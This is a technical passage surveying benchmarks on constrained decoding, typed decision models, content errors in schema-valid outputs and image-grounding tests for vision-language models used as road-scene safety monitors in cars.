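The time cost depends heavily on the software. Geng and colleagues timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a data-centre processor. From their median figures for function-call schemas, a record of 60 tokens would take:

| Software | First token | Each later token | 60 tokens |
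|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms | 1.0 s |
| Guidance | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms | 0.6 s |
| llama.cpp | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms | 2.0 s |
| Outlines | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms | 5.4 s |

Guidance is faster than unconstrained generation because it skips the model wherever the schema leaves only one possibility, as with braces and field names. Compiling the schema takes Outlines about 3.5 seconds, which is most of the delay before its first token. The car's schema never changes, so the system can compile it once before the drive and store the result. These tests used text prompts, and a camera image would add to the wait for the first token.

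### Coverage and compliance

JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub projects, function-call definitions and configuration files. Geng and colleagues used most of them to compare four open-source packages (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the built-in enforcement in OpenAI's and Google's hosted models.

Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the software accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output then follows the schema. Dividing empirical by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which measures how far a developer can trust the software once it has accepted a schema. The first three columns of figures are for schemas with 10 to 30 fields:

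| Software | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance | Compliance, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Guidance | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| llama.cpp | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| XGrammar | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Outlines | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | under 1% accepted |

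(The published compliance rate for Outlines on the smaller schemas is 0.83, but its two coverage figures imply 0.69.)

OpenAI's software accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. For a monitor with one fixed schema, rejection is a smaller problem than poor compliance, because a developer whose schema is rejected finds out immediately and can simplify it, while poor compliance may not show until the car is on the road. The hosted services ran different models from the open-source packages, so their coverage isn't directly comparable.

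Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for compilation and another 40 for generation, but some features took Outlines up to 10 minutes. One was the list of allowed values, which makes up almost all of the example car's schema.

A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of cases. Software is under-constrained if it permits an invalid record. XGrammar failed to compile cases in 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 and was under-constrained in 1. For a safety monitor, a compile error is much better than permitting an invalid record. Running an ordinary validator on the finished record also makes sense, since checking six short fields takes almost no time.

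These figures describe software from 2025, and packages of this kind change quickly. A team choosing one now would learn more from running its own schema a few thousand times on the version it plans to install.

### When no usable record arrives

Constrained decoding ensures that each token can continue a valid record, but it does not ensure that the model finishes the record. Hosted services limit the number of tokens in an answer, and according to Microsoft's interface reference, this limit includes reasoning tokens. A model that reasons at length can therefore reach the limit before it writes the first field. This kind of truncation affected some answers in Adejumo and colleagues' driving-clip experiments.

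A model may also refuse, perhaps because the image shows an injured person. If the service returns the refusal separately from the record, the program can tell that it has no record. If the mask applies to every token, the model cannot write a refusal and has to fill in the fields anyway, which is the "unclear" problem again but harder to notice.

Unsupported schema features cause requests to fail before generation begins. The usual remedy is to remove the feature from the schema and enforce its rule in ordinary code. That works until someone changes the provider or updates the software, so the schema needs testing again after each change.

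Finally, the answer may be late. The program needs its own deadline, because a network connection can wait much longer than is safe in a moving car. It should also log timeouts separately from "cannot_tell" answers, because a timeout reflects the state of the computer or network rather than the scene, and the safety controller may need to respond to the two differently.

### How typed decision models work

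Typed decision models do not generate text. TypeSafe AI launched the first prominent one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026). OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which runs on its GPT-6 Luna model and became generally available on 22 October.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines this type of model by its interface. A request contains a state, such as a text or a table of measurements, and one or more questions, each with a finite list of options. The model returns a probability for every option and no free text. The caller can supply new options with each request, whereas an ordinary classifier's options are fixed in training.

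*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the calculation. The model computes a score z for each option, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ exp(z_l/T),

where the sum covers only the options in the request. The temperature T makes the distribution sharper or flatter without changing the order of the options.

The scores can come from a dedicated output layer or from an ordinary language model. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes the first approach, in which the software inserts a marker into the input for each option and the network produces one number at each marker. *GLiDE* (2026) uses the second. It gives each option a one-letter code and ends the prompt with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be one of the letters. In its example, about a parcel that arrived damaged, the desired output is 0.64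 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information. Both approaches produce all the scores in a single pass, whereas written answers need another pass for every token.

For the "unclear" example, this arithmetic gives the same result as masking. If the request offers only "normal" and "anomaly", and T is 1, the scores from the same language model become 0.75 and 0.25. The program receives the 0.25, which a written "normal" would hide, but the 0.6 for "unclear" is still missing. Setting T to 2 changes the figures to 0.63 and 0.37, so they need checking against outcomes, as do confidence scores that a model writes. OpenAI advises developers always to include a fallback option such as "other", according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API*.

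Jev and the Decisions API both offer three types of answer: a choice between options, a probability for a yes-or-no question, and a score on an ordered scale. The score can mislead because it is an average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives a hazard a 50% chance of level 0 (none) and a 50% chance of level 3 (severe), the score is 1.5. A controller that treats 1.5 as a moderate hazard is responding to a situation to which the model assigned zero probability. The separate probabilities are more useful to a safety monitor than the score.

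A typed decision model also answers each question in a request without access to its other answers. It could report no sign in one field and a sign on a vehicle in another, so the code has to check for contradictions. It can't describe the scene first and use that description for its verdict unless the developer sends a second request.

A more basic restriction for a car is that Jev doesn't accept images, although the Decisions API does (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*). A car using Jev would need another component to describe the scene in text, and that component's mistakes would carry over into Jev's output, as happened with the text-only monitor of 2023.

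### Response times and a 5G test

The vendors' main claim is speed. TypeSafe states that Jev answers in 70 to 500 ms. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) claims that the service is up to ten times faster than the same model through its general interface. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* that OpenAI gave a figure of about 150 ms at the launch.

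A test cited in *Learning to Formalize* (2026) gives some outside support for these orders of magnitude. Jev's median response time was 138 ms, compared with 8.4 seconds for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote its answers and 1.0 second when software read option probabilities from the Qwen model instead. At 20 m/s, a vehicle would travel about 3 m, 168 m and 20 m in those times. The systems ran on different hardware, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of the method.

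Kourtis and Xilouris (2026) ran more relevant tests in *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control*, because they tested such models against control-loop deadlines. Their testbed runs real 5G core-network software with simulated phones and base stations. The models decide which cell should take over a connection, whether a service is breaking its performance agreement, how urgent an intervention is, and how severe an anomaly is. The inputs are measurements, not images, and the correct answers come from simulator rules.

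They compared Jev with two open systems. Laya is a small model they trained on these questions, and AnyJev reads option probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without further training. They also trained a plain classifier.

| System | Accuracy on the standard questions | Accuracy on changed questions | Time within which 99% of answers arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, trained | 0.92 | not applicable | 24 ms |
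| Laya, trained | 0.90 | 0.41 | 26 ms |
| AnyJev | 0.44 | 0.81 | 283 ms |
| Jev | 0.67 | 0.99 | 596 ms |

The times are for a choice between four options. With eight options, AnyJev took 873 ms because it repeats the question with the options in different orders to cancel any preference for a particular letter. Jev's median was 281 ms over an open connection, within TypeSafe's claimed range, but 726 ms when each request opened a new connection. Jev runs on the vendor's servers, so its times include internet delay and could easily be longer for a car on a mobile network.

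Kourtis and Xilouris counted a system as suitable for a decision if 99% of its answers met the deadline and it could act on at least half of the cases while taking wrong actions in no more than 5% of all cases. By that standard, the trained local models suit loops with deadlines of 100 ms or longer, but only for the questions they were trained on. For new questions, Jev and AnyJev become suitable at deadlines of 0.5 to 1 second. All of these systems are fast enough for a monitor that reports every 2 seconds, but Jev and AnyJev are too slow for the car's 20 Hz control loop.

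The trained Laya model also failed in a way that no format check can detect. When the question was changed but the measurements and options stayed the same, it gave its answer to the old question at least 98% of the time. When asked for the most heavily loaded neighbouring cell, Laya was right in 0.9% of cases and AnyJev in 99%. A confidence threshold didn't solve the problem, because Laya's confidence was still high enough to act on most of these cases, and 80% of all cases with the neighbouring-cell question ended in a wrong action. Rewording the original question hardly changed Laya's accuracy, but this isn't evidence of robustness, since its answers barely depended on the question.

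If the example car used a model like this, and an engineer changed the question from objects in the lane to objects in the next lane, every record could still match the schema but describe the wrong lane. Kourtis and Xilouris recommend accepting only combinations of question and options on which engineers have calibrated the model. Teaching Laya a new question took 100 labelled examples and a full round of training, which raised its accuracy from 0.9% to 81%.

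They also tested whether a slower language model could take over difficult cases. On their processor, a compact version of the Qwen model took 94 ms to produce its first token and 22.1 ms for each one after that. A deadline of D milliseconds therefore allows at most 1 + (D − 94)/22.1 tokens. One second is enough for 41 tokens, but the shortest answer in the test was 45 tokens long.

Running both models on one processor caused further delays. Laya had to make a decision every 50 ms and normally took about 36 ms, but it took 62 ms while the language model was writing, so each decision added 12 ms to the backlog. Judging from the load figures, a written answer took about 6 seconds, which would leave Laya roughly 1.5 seconds behind by the end of the answer. Even with only one written answer every 50 seconds, 20% of Laya's decisions were late. Processing overdue decisions together kept all of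 them within 250 ms, but 12% to 56% still missed a 100 ms deadline. A car that runs its fast detector and its monitoring model on the same chip could have the same problem, even if each meets its deadline when tested alone.

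## Valid records with wrong content

A record can follow the schema and still contain wrong values. To measure how often this happens, researchers give a model inputs with known answers and score each record separately against the schema and the answers. The two scores can differ widely. Some errors also have worse effects than others. Labeling a cyclist as a pedestrian may not change what the controller does, but missing a stopped car can cause a collision.

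### How large the gap is

In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), Singh, Khurdula and colleagues tested 21 models on extracting facts from encyclopedia paragraphs, document pages and recorded meetings into a fixed schema. In one task, the model receives two paragraphs about film directors and has to return each director's name and nationality, along with a true-or-false answer to whether the two have the same nationality.

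Value accuracy is the share of individual values that match the correct answer exactly. A record that breaks the schema scores zero.

| Source | Tasks | Schema compliance | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 0.858–0.999 | 0.693–0.830 |
| Document images | 209 | 0.746–0.995 | 0.427–0.672 |
| Meetings | 115 | 0.539–0.991 | 0.088–0.237 |

On text, 16 models followed the schema more than 97% of the time, with value accuracy between 0.754 and 0.830. (Singh and colleagues give 0.693 as the low end of this range, but that score belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which followed the schema only 85.8% of the time.) Few records had every value right. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct.

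Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. "United States" counts as wrong if the correct answer is "American", and a list in the wrong order loses points. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score rises from 0.825 to 0.887. A schema with fixed categories, like the example car's, avoids this problem.

Software converted the pages to text before the models received them, so the image scores don't measure vision. Gemma-4-31B had the best image score, 0.672, but ranked eleventh on text. These results show that a model's ranking can change with the source, but they provide little evidence of how well it reads a road scene.

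Small error rates also add up across fields. If each of the car's six model-written fields is right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 83% of records (0.97⁶) are right in all six fields. The safety controller would receive a record with at least one error about every 12 seconds.

### What the controller would see

Content errors differ in what they make the car do:

| Error | False record | Likely effect |
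|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | A billboard stop sign has the setting "normal_mount" | The car brakes for a picture |
| Wrong number | An obstacle 60 m away appears at 75 m (in a schema with distances) | The car brakes too late |
| Invented object | The lane contains "other" when it is empty | A needless fallback |
| Omitted hazard | The lane contains "none" when a car has stopped in it | No extra precaution |
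| Contradiction | There is no sign, but its setting is "on_vehicle" | Depends on which field the code reads |
| Constant default | The road is "dry" in every record | No effect until the road is wet or snowy |

*DriveSafe* (2026) gives driving examples of several of these errors. Qwen2.5-VL described a cyclist as a crossing pedestrian, and in another scene missed a car that had stopped in the lane ahead. The example car's schema puts both cyclists and pedestrians under "ordinary_traffic", so the first error would not change the record, but the second would leave the controller without a warning.

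Constant defaults are easy to overlook because they can score well. Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, asked three small open vision-language models to fill in hazard records for 500 road images from Bangladesh. The last column shows what a program would score if it ignored the images and always gave the most common answer:

| Field | Models' accuracy | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
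| Hazard present | 88.0–89.2% | 89.0% ("yes") |
| Hazard category | 27.6–38.2% | 41.0% (rickshaw or easybike) |
| Timing of the risk | 1.6–12.4% | 80.8% ("latent") |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B came close to giving every image the same category, choosing rickshaw for 426 of the 500. InternVL3-8B had the best accuracy on severity, 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 high-severity scenes.

A retry can make an invalid record valid without correcting its content. In 215 answers, MiniCPM-V-4.6 gave the timing as "both immediate and latent", although the schema allowed only "both". One retry fixed the wording, but the answers were still wrong because "both" was not correct for any of the 500 images.

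The timing scores may make the models look weaker than they are. Whether a hazard is latent is partly a matter of judgement, and one student labelled each image before a central review. The researchers also ran Qwen in the 4-bit NF4 format, which sharply reduced a different model's detections in tests by Runwal and colleagues.

Another field recorded whether the scene might lead a model to report things that aren't there. The annotators marked yes for 64.8% of the images, and the models did so for less than 1%. A field where a model flags its own likely mistakes is therefore a poor safeguard, at least with models like these.

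### Wrong numbers in object detection

ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when every part works as specified but cannot cope with the situation, such as glare that hides a pedestrian. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026), Zhou, Ding and colleagues tested ten models on 1,126 frames with bad weather, glare or unusual objects. They prompted the models for a JSON list with each object's class and the position and size of a box around it. They also drew ruler marks along two edges of each image to help with the coordinates.

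The boxes were scored by overlap, the area shared by the model's box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. When 50% overlap was enough, Gemini 3 had a mean average precision of 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of the two conventional detectors in the test. Averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%, its score was 0.407, slightly below the 0.420 of RT-DETRv4, one of those detectors. Gemini 3 also found more of the objects than either detector, but its boxes fitted a little less tightly than RT-DETRv4's.

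Without the ruler, Gemini 3's scores fell to 0.525 and 0.307, and RT-DETRv4 beat every vision-language model on every measure. The JSON format was the same in both tests, so a developer who checked only the format would not have noticed the drop.

A box can pass the 50% overlap test and still cause a controller to misjudge distance. A box with the correct width but only 80% of the correct height has an overlap of 80%. If the controller estimates distance from the box's height, it will place an obstacle 60 m away at 75 m.

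The format can also cause errors. The prompt requires coordinates as fractions of the image size, rounded to two decimal places. In an image 800 pixels wide, this rounding can shift the centre of a box by 4 pixels. For a distant object 10 pixels wide, that shift reduces the overlap to 6/14, or 43%, so the detection counts as wrong.

Zhou and colleagues consider these models too slow for real-time detection and suggest using them to check a conventional detector. The results support this, since the better models improve recall in difficult scenes while the detector gives more reliable positions.

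### Unsafe acceptance

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) separated dangerous errors from other errors in a simpler task, taking restaurant orders. Each of 300 written orders had to be converted into a record that marked it as accepted, needing clarification or rejected for safety. A record counted as a semantic success only if the decision, every item and every stated restriction were correct. An unsafe acceptance was an accepted order that conflicted with the customer's allergy or diet, or that included an item not on the menu.

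These are the results with the schema enforced:

| Model | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma, for example, accepted an order of satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Its unsafe acceptance rate of 41.7% is also misleadingly low, because half of the orders were of kinds that no model accepted unsafely. Gemma unsafely accepted 125 of the other 150 orders, or 83%.

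Enforcing the schema had little effect on whether the content was correct. When Li asked for the format only in the prompt, schema validity was lower for Llama (68.7%) and Gemma (91.7%), but semantic success differed by less than 5 percentage points for every model. Enforcement did reduce unsafe acceptances, from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma.

These percentages don't apply to road scenes, but the way of counting errors does. Accepting an unsafe order corresponds to the car's monitor wrongly reporting "normal". GPT-OSS got some detail wrong in almost a fifth of its records but accepted no unsafe orders, so an overall error rate can make a monitor look safer or more dangerous than it is.

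Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules in ordinary code, and refusing to execute any that fail. Such a check is harder in a car, which has no complete list of what is on the road. Refusal is also riskier in a car, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash rather than a lost sale.

### Whether enforcement makes the content worse

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters the same 1,000 short problems, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The accuracy figures include right answers in invalid records, which a program would reject. Sorting the answers by what the program receives gives a different picture:

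| Result | Schema requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

The number of usable correct answers hardly changed. Enforcement mostly replaced answers that the program would have rejected with wrong answers that it would accept. This is worse for a safety controller, which can respond to a missing record but not to an error it can't detect.

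Enforcing the format made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate because the model had followed it so badly without enforcement, but the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0% to 23.7% with enforcement.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking shouldn't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Let P be the probability that the unmasked model writes the correct answer. At each token of that answer, add up the probabilities of all permitted tokens, and let Z be the product of these sums. With the mask, the probability of the correct answer is

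P′ = P/Z.

Z is at most 1, so P′ is at least P. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer. If the correct answer is "unclear" but the schema allows only "normal" and "anomaly", P′ is zero.

Their experimental results are consistent with the proof. When prompts and formats were matched, constrained decoding equalled or beat unconstrained decoding on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, with gains of up to 17.4%.

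The mask can still increase the number of false records without contradicting the proof. In the earlier example where "unusual" and "unclear" share their first token, the mask leaves the probability of a correct "normal" at 0.3 but raises that of a false "unusual" from 0.1 to 0.7. The controller therefore receives many more records that are valid but wrong.

In Ray's calendar task, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid records every time, with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This result is hard to reconcile with the proof, because a mask that removes only invalid tokens should change almost nothing when the answers are already valid. The software may have imposed something that the schema doesn't require, such as a particular spacing or field order.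 A developer therefore needs to test the exact software that will run in the car.

Results for larger and newer models are mixed but more encouraging. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open and four commercial models on mathematics, science and logic questions. On average, the open models lost 3.9 points when the prompt asked for a structured format and another 1.6 when the software enforced it. Three newer commercial models did about as well or better with enforced JSON (−2.0 to +7.6 points). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes most of the loss to enforcement, which lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

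Both findings could be right for the models and software tested. A more consistent finding is that models do worse when the format keeps them from writing out their reasoning before they answer. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of difficult mathematics problems in free text but only 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it skipped the reasoning. Naming a road surface probably takes less reasoning than solving these problems, so a monitor may lose less accuracy, but none of these experiments used images. A developer can measure the effect by running the same images with and without format enforcement and counting the valid but false records.

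### Forced answers and misleading names

A required field can lead a model to invent a value that it wouldn't give in prose. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models about the replies to social-media posts but showed them only the number of replies. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it made up a reaction in 2% of trials. It made one up in all 40 trials when a field for the mood of the replies was required, and in none when every field had a way to report missing evidence.

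Weaker models often invented an answer even when they could report insufficient evidence. Nine open models did so in 60% to 100% of trials. In a further test with constrained decoding, five open models never reported insufficient evidence for the mood of the replies. So the "cannot_tell" values in the car's schema help only if the chosen model uses them, which engineers can test with images that don't show the answer.

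The names of the options can cause errors too. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), Sun, Shi and colleagues tested three typed decision models on two-option questions (1,200 for Jev and Laya and 1,800 for Open-Jev). Each option had a name and a written definition. The researchers swapped the definitions, so that "no" meant, for example, that a person should inspect the case. A model that follows the definitions should then switch to the other name to keep the same underlying decision.

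| Model | Decisions changed, "yes" and "no" | Decisions changed, "0" and "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 76.9% | 6.5% |
| Jev | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Open-Jev | 19.5% | 3.6% |

For Laya, the swap also lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 93.8% to 23.2%, although every answer was still one of the permitted options. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. At 23.2%, the model usually ranks the positive case below the negative one, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

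Sun and colleagues suggest giving options neutral names and putting the meaning in the definitions. This worked on questions with two options, but with three to sixteen, replacing the names with letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. For the example car, it seems safer to choose names that match their definitions. The road-surface value "snow" also covers ice, and a model that follows the name rather than the definition might report an icy road without snow as "wet" or "dry". Renaming the value "snow_or_ice" removes the conflict.

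### What checks can catch

A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative distance. It wouldn't catch a meeting wrongly recorded as 180 minutes or an obstacle wrongly recorded at 75 m, because both values are possible. For fields with a fixed list of values, the schema already rejects anything outside the list.

A consistency check compares fields with each other. In the car's schema, the sign's setting should be "not_applicable" if and only if there is no sign. This rule excludes 9 of the 30 possible combinations of those two fields. The schema allows 4,320 records across the six fields that the model writes, and 3,024 of them pass the check. Almost all of those would be false for any particular scene.

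The rule is still worth having because it closes a gap in the code that computes the scene status. If the model reports a stop sign with the setting "not_applicable", the code returns "normal". The consistency check should run first and return "cannot_tell", since a contradiction shows that a field is wrong but not which one.

Consistency checks work poorly against a single misunderstanding that affects several fields. If the model mistakes the billboard for a real sign, it will probably report "stop_sign", "normal_mount" and nothing else unusual, and these values agree perfectly. The remaining errors need information from elsewhere:

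| Error | Another source of information |
|---|---|
| Wrong road surface | Thermometer, rain sensor, measured wheel slip |
| Wrong distance | Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light |
| Invented or omitted object in the lane | Radar, lidar or a conventional object detector |
| Picture mistaken for a real sign | Map of road types and known signs |
| Constant default | Test scenes with known answers |

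These sources also have limits. A temperature reading of 25 °C makes snow implausible but doesn't show whether the road is wet or dry. When two sources disagree, the controller has to decide which to use. It can assume the more slippery road surface, but with a possible stop sign on a motorway, braking and continuing could both be dangerous.

Semantic anomalies are the hardest to check this way, although they are the main reason for adding the model. Radar and lidar can confirm that a billboard is there, but not that the stop sign on it is only a picture. A map could show that motorways have no stop signs, but it won't list a truck carrying traffic lights.

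A constant default is also hard to notice in normal driving, because a monitor that always returns "normal" produces much the same log as a good monitor when nothing unusual happens. Engineers can expose it only by including enough unusual scenes in the test.

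## Testing whether the record depends on the scene

A monitor can produce a correct record without using the camera image, because a constant default is often correct. The monitor adds safety only if its records are grounded, meaning that their values depend on the relevant content of the image. Engineers can test for grounding by altering the image in controlled ways and checking whether the record changes when it should. Most of these tests need no labelled answers, so a team can easily repeat them after changing the model or the prompt.

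### Right answers without the image

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) describes a test in which noise replaced the pictures. The models still averaged over 95% on questions about normal scenes, because they could infer the answers from what usually occurs together. They did much worse on scenes that contradict common sense, which is another reason to include unusual scenes in the test.

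*SurgCheck* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about surgical images. Without the image, a fine-tuned model's score for naming the surgical action fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That count includes lucky guesses by any of the five, so each model alone would score lower.

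### A set of altered images

The fullest test procedure comes from *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, in which de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues scored 32,874 model calls. In the main test, a model sees a frame from highway-env, a simple traffic simulator that draws the road from above, and chooses whether to go straight, slow down, stop, move left or move right. The researchers then change the image, keep the prompt the same, and compare each answer with the one for the original frame.

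| Input | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The same image again | How often the model contradicts itself | Whether either answer is right |
| Plain grey or random coloured pixels | Whether the answer depends on having a picture of a road | Whether the model uses any details of the road |
| No image | What the model answers from the prompt alone | How it treats a bad image, since the request itself has changed |
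| Another frame, from the same or a different scenario | Whether the answer depends on this particular scene | Much about a single frame, since two scenes can need the same answer |
| A mirror image | Whether "left" and "right" follow the layout | Anything, if the model never answers "left" or "right" |

The researchers also run policies that ignore the image, such as always slowing, through the same simulator. If a model does no better than these policies, its driving results are not evidence that it uses the image.

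The grey image is especially useful for the example car because the correct record for that image is known in advance. Visibility should be "poor" and every other model-written field should be "cannot_tell". If the model returns "dry" for a grey rectangle, the value reflects what roads are usually like.

### Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself

Hosted models can give different answers to identical requests, even at settings meant to prevent it. Some of the changes that follow an altered image would therefore have happened anyway. De Curtò and colleagues measure this noise floor by sending each image twice. If agree(a, b) is the share of frames on which two inputs lead to the same action, then

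image dependence = 1 − agree(real, grey)

noise floor = 1 − agree(real, repeat)

adjusted dependence = image dependence − noise floor.

Results for Kimi-K3, one of five hosted models in the test, show why the noise floor is subtracted. On 144 frames, the model's answer to the grey image matched its answer to the real one 22.9% of the time (about 33 frames), which gives an image dependence of 0.771. Its two answers to the identical image matched only 20.8% of the time (about 30 frames), which gives a noise floor of 0.792. The adjusted dependence is therefore −0.021, so the 0.771 is not evidence that the model uses the picture.

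The same test, run thirty minutes earlier, gave an adjusted dependence of 0.160. De Curtò and colleagues say the change of sign is consistent with random answers and classify the model as random with respect to the image.

That may go slightly too far, because adjusted dependence can be zero even when the image matters. Suppose a model answers "slow" or "stop" to a real frame with equal probability, but answers "slow" to a grey frame 90% of the time and "stop" 10% of the time. Two answers to the real frame agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An answer to the real frame and one to the grey frame agree with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is also 0.5. The adjusted dependence is therefore zero, although the image changes the odds of each answer. A separate statistical test found that Kimi-K3's mix of actions differed between types of input. Sending each image ten or twenty times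 and comparing the full distributions would show whether its answers depend on the image. Even if they do, a monitor that contradicts itself on four out of five identical images is unusable.

The settings may also have contributed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Kimi-K3 ran out of tokens on 60% of calls. With a higher limit and JSON output, it answered in an average of 36 tokens, apparently at random. The researchers don't claim that the model answers at random under all conditions.

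Missing answers cause a different error. One model returned no readable action for 54 of 144 grey frames but for only 1 of 144 real ones. Counting every output made the model look strongly dependent on the image, while counting only readable actions showed no dependence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that GPT-5.5 gave an empty answer 79% of the time without the image and still did so 38% of the time with it. A team should decide before the test how to count missing records.

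### Detecting a picture without reading it

MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the highest possible adjusted dependence, 1.000, but its answers hardly depended on the traffic. It chose "slow" for 142 of the 144 real frames and "stop" for every grey, noisy or missing image. When the researchers swapped in a frame from another scenario, its answer stayed the same 98.6% of the time. A monitor like this could detect a covered lens but not an obstacle, which is why the grey-image test isn't enough by itself.

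Qwen2.5-VL-72B did much better. It chose "stop" at a median distance of 5.0 m from the vehicle ahead, "slow" at 26.8 m and "left" at 33.2 m, although the prompt didn't ask for that ordering. It also stopped whenever it had no real picture, which is sensible when a camera fails. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner distinguished distances less precisely, and it chose "straight" on 39 of the 81 frames with an obstacle within 18 m. Its answers depended on the scene but were often dangerous, so a grounding test can't replace a test of correctness.

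In a real car, dirt or spray is more likely to cover part of the lens than all of it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested partly blacked-out images on 300 yes-or-no questions. These are the results for LLaVA, an older open model:

| Image | Wrong "no" answers, as a share of true "yes" cases | Wrong "yes" answers, as a share of true "no" cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8% | 4% |
| Blacked out, level 0.5 | 22% | 1% |
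| Blacked out, level 0.75 | 39% | 5% |
| Removed | 100% | 0% |

As less of the picture is visible, this model answers "no" more often. If a car's monitor behaved the same way, a dirty lens would make it miss more hazards without raising more false alarms, and the log would show nothing unusual. Engineers can check for this by masking parts of test images that contain known hazards and seeing whether the fields change to "cannot_tell" or "none".

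### Left and right

The mirror test exposed a failure that no other test did. In the view from above, the road runs horizontally, so flipping the picture top to bottom swaps the driver's left and right without reversing the traffic. A model that moves left because the left lane is clear should move right in the flipped picture.

The two models that had passed the distance test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Cosmos3, both failed the flip test. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had answered "left" on 50 real frames. On the flipped versions, it answered "slow" 25 times, "left" 24 times and "stop" once. It never answered "right" to any image in the test, and its "left" seems to have meant that the road was clear enough to proceed. Cosmos3 failed on all 13 of its "left" and "right" answers.

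A mirror test is harder to interpret with a forward camera, because writing on signs runs backwards and traffic appears on the wrong side of the road. The example car's schema also has no field for left or right. A better test for this car uses pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as the same stop sign on a post and on a billboard. The record's entry for the sign's setting should change between the two images, and its entry for the road surface should stay the same.

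### Perfect format, poor geometry

In a second test, de Curtò and colleagues had six open models, with about 7 to 12 billion parameters each, describe the scene in fixed fields. Ordinary code then chose the action from those fields. To make the task easier, the researchers enlarged the image and added a legend, a 10 m ruler and fixed thresholds. They tested the models on 288 frames with their mirror images, then ran 12 simulated drives per model.

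Every record from all six models was readable, but none of the models passed the test. To pass, a model also had to tell near from far with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75, describe mirrored scenes consistently and use several different actions.

| Reader | Balanced accuracy, near or far | Average distance error | Correct left–right exchanges | Drives with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic image reader | 1.000 | 0.090 m | 10 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
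| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.867 | 13.1 m | 9 of 93 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 4-12B | 0.858 | 16.0 m | 0 of 43 | 8 of 12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.641 | 11.0 m | 4 of 199 | 1 of 12 |
| Ministral 3-8B | 0.534 | 6.2 m | 15 of 112 | 1 of 12 |
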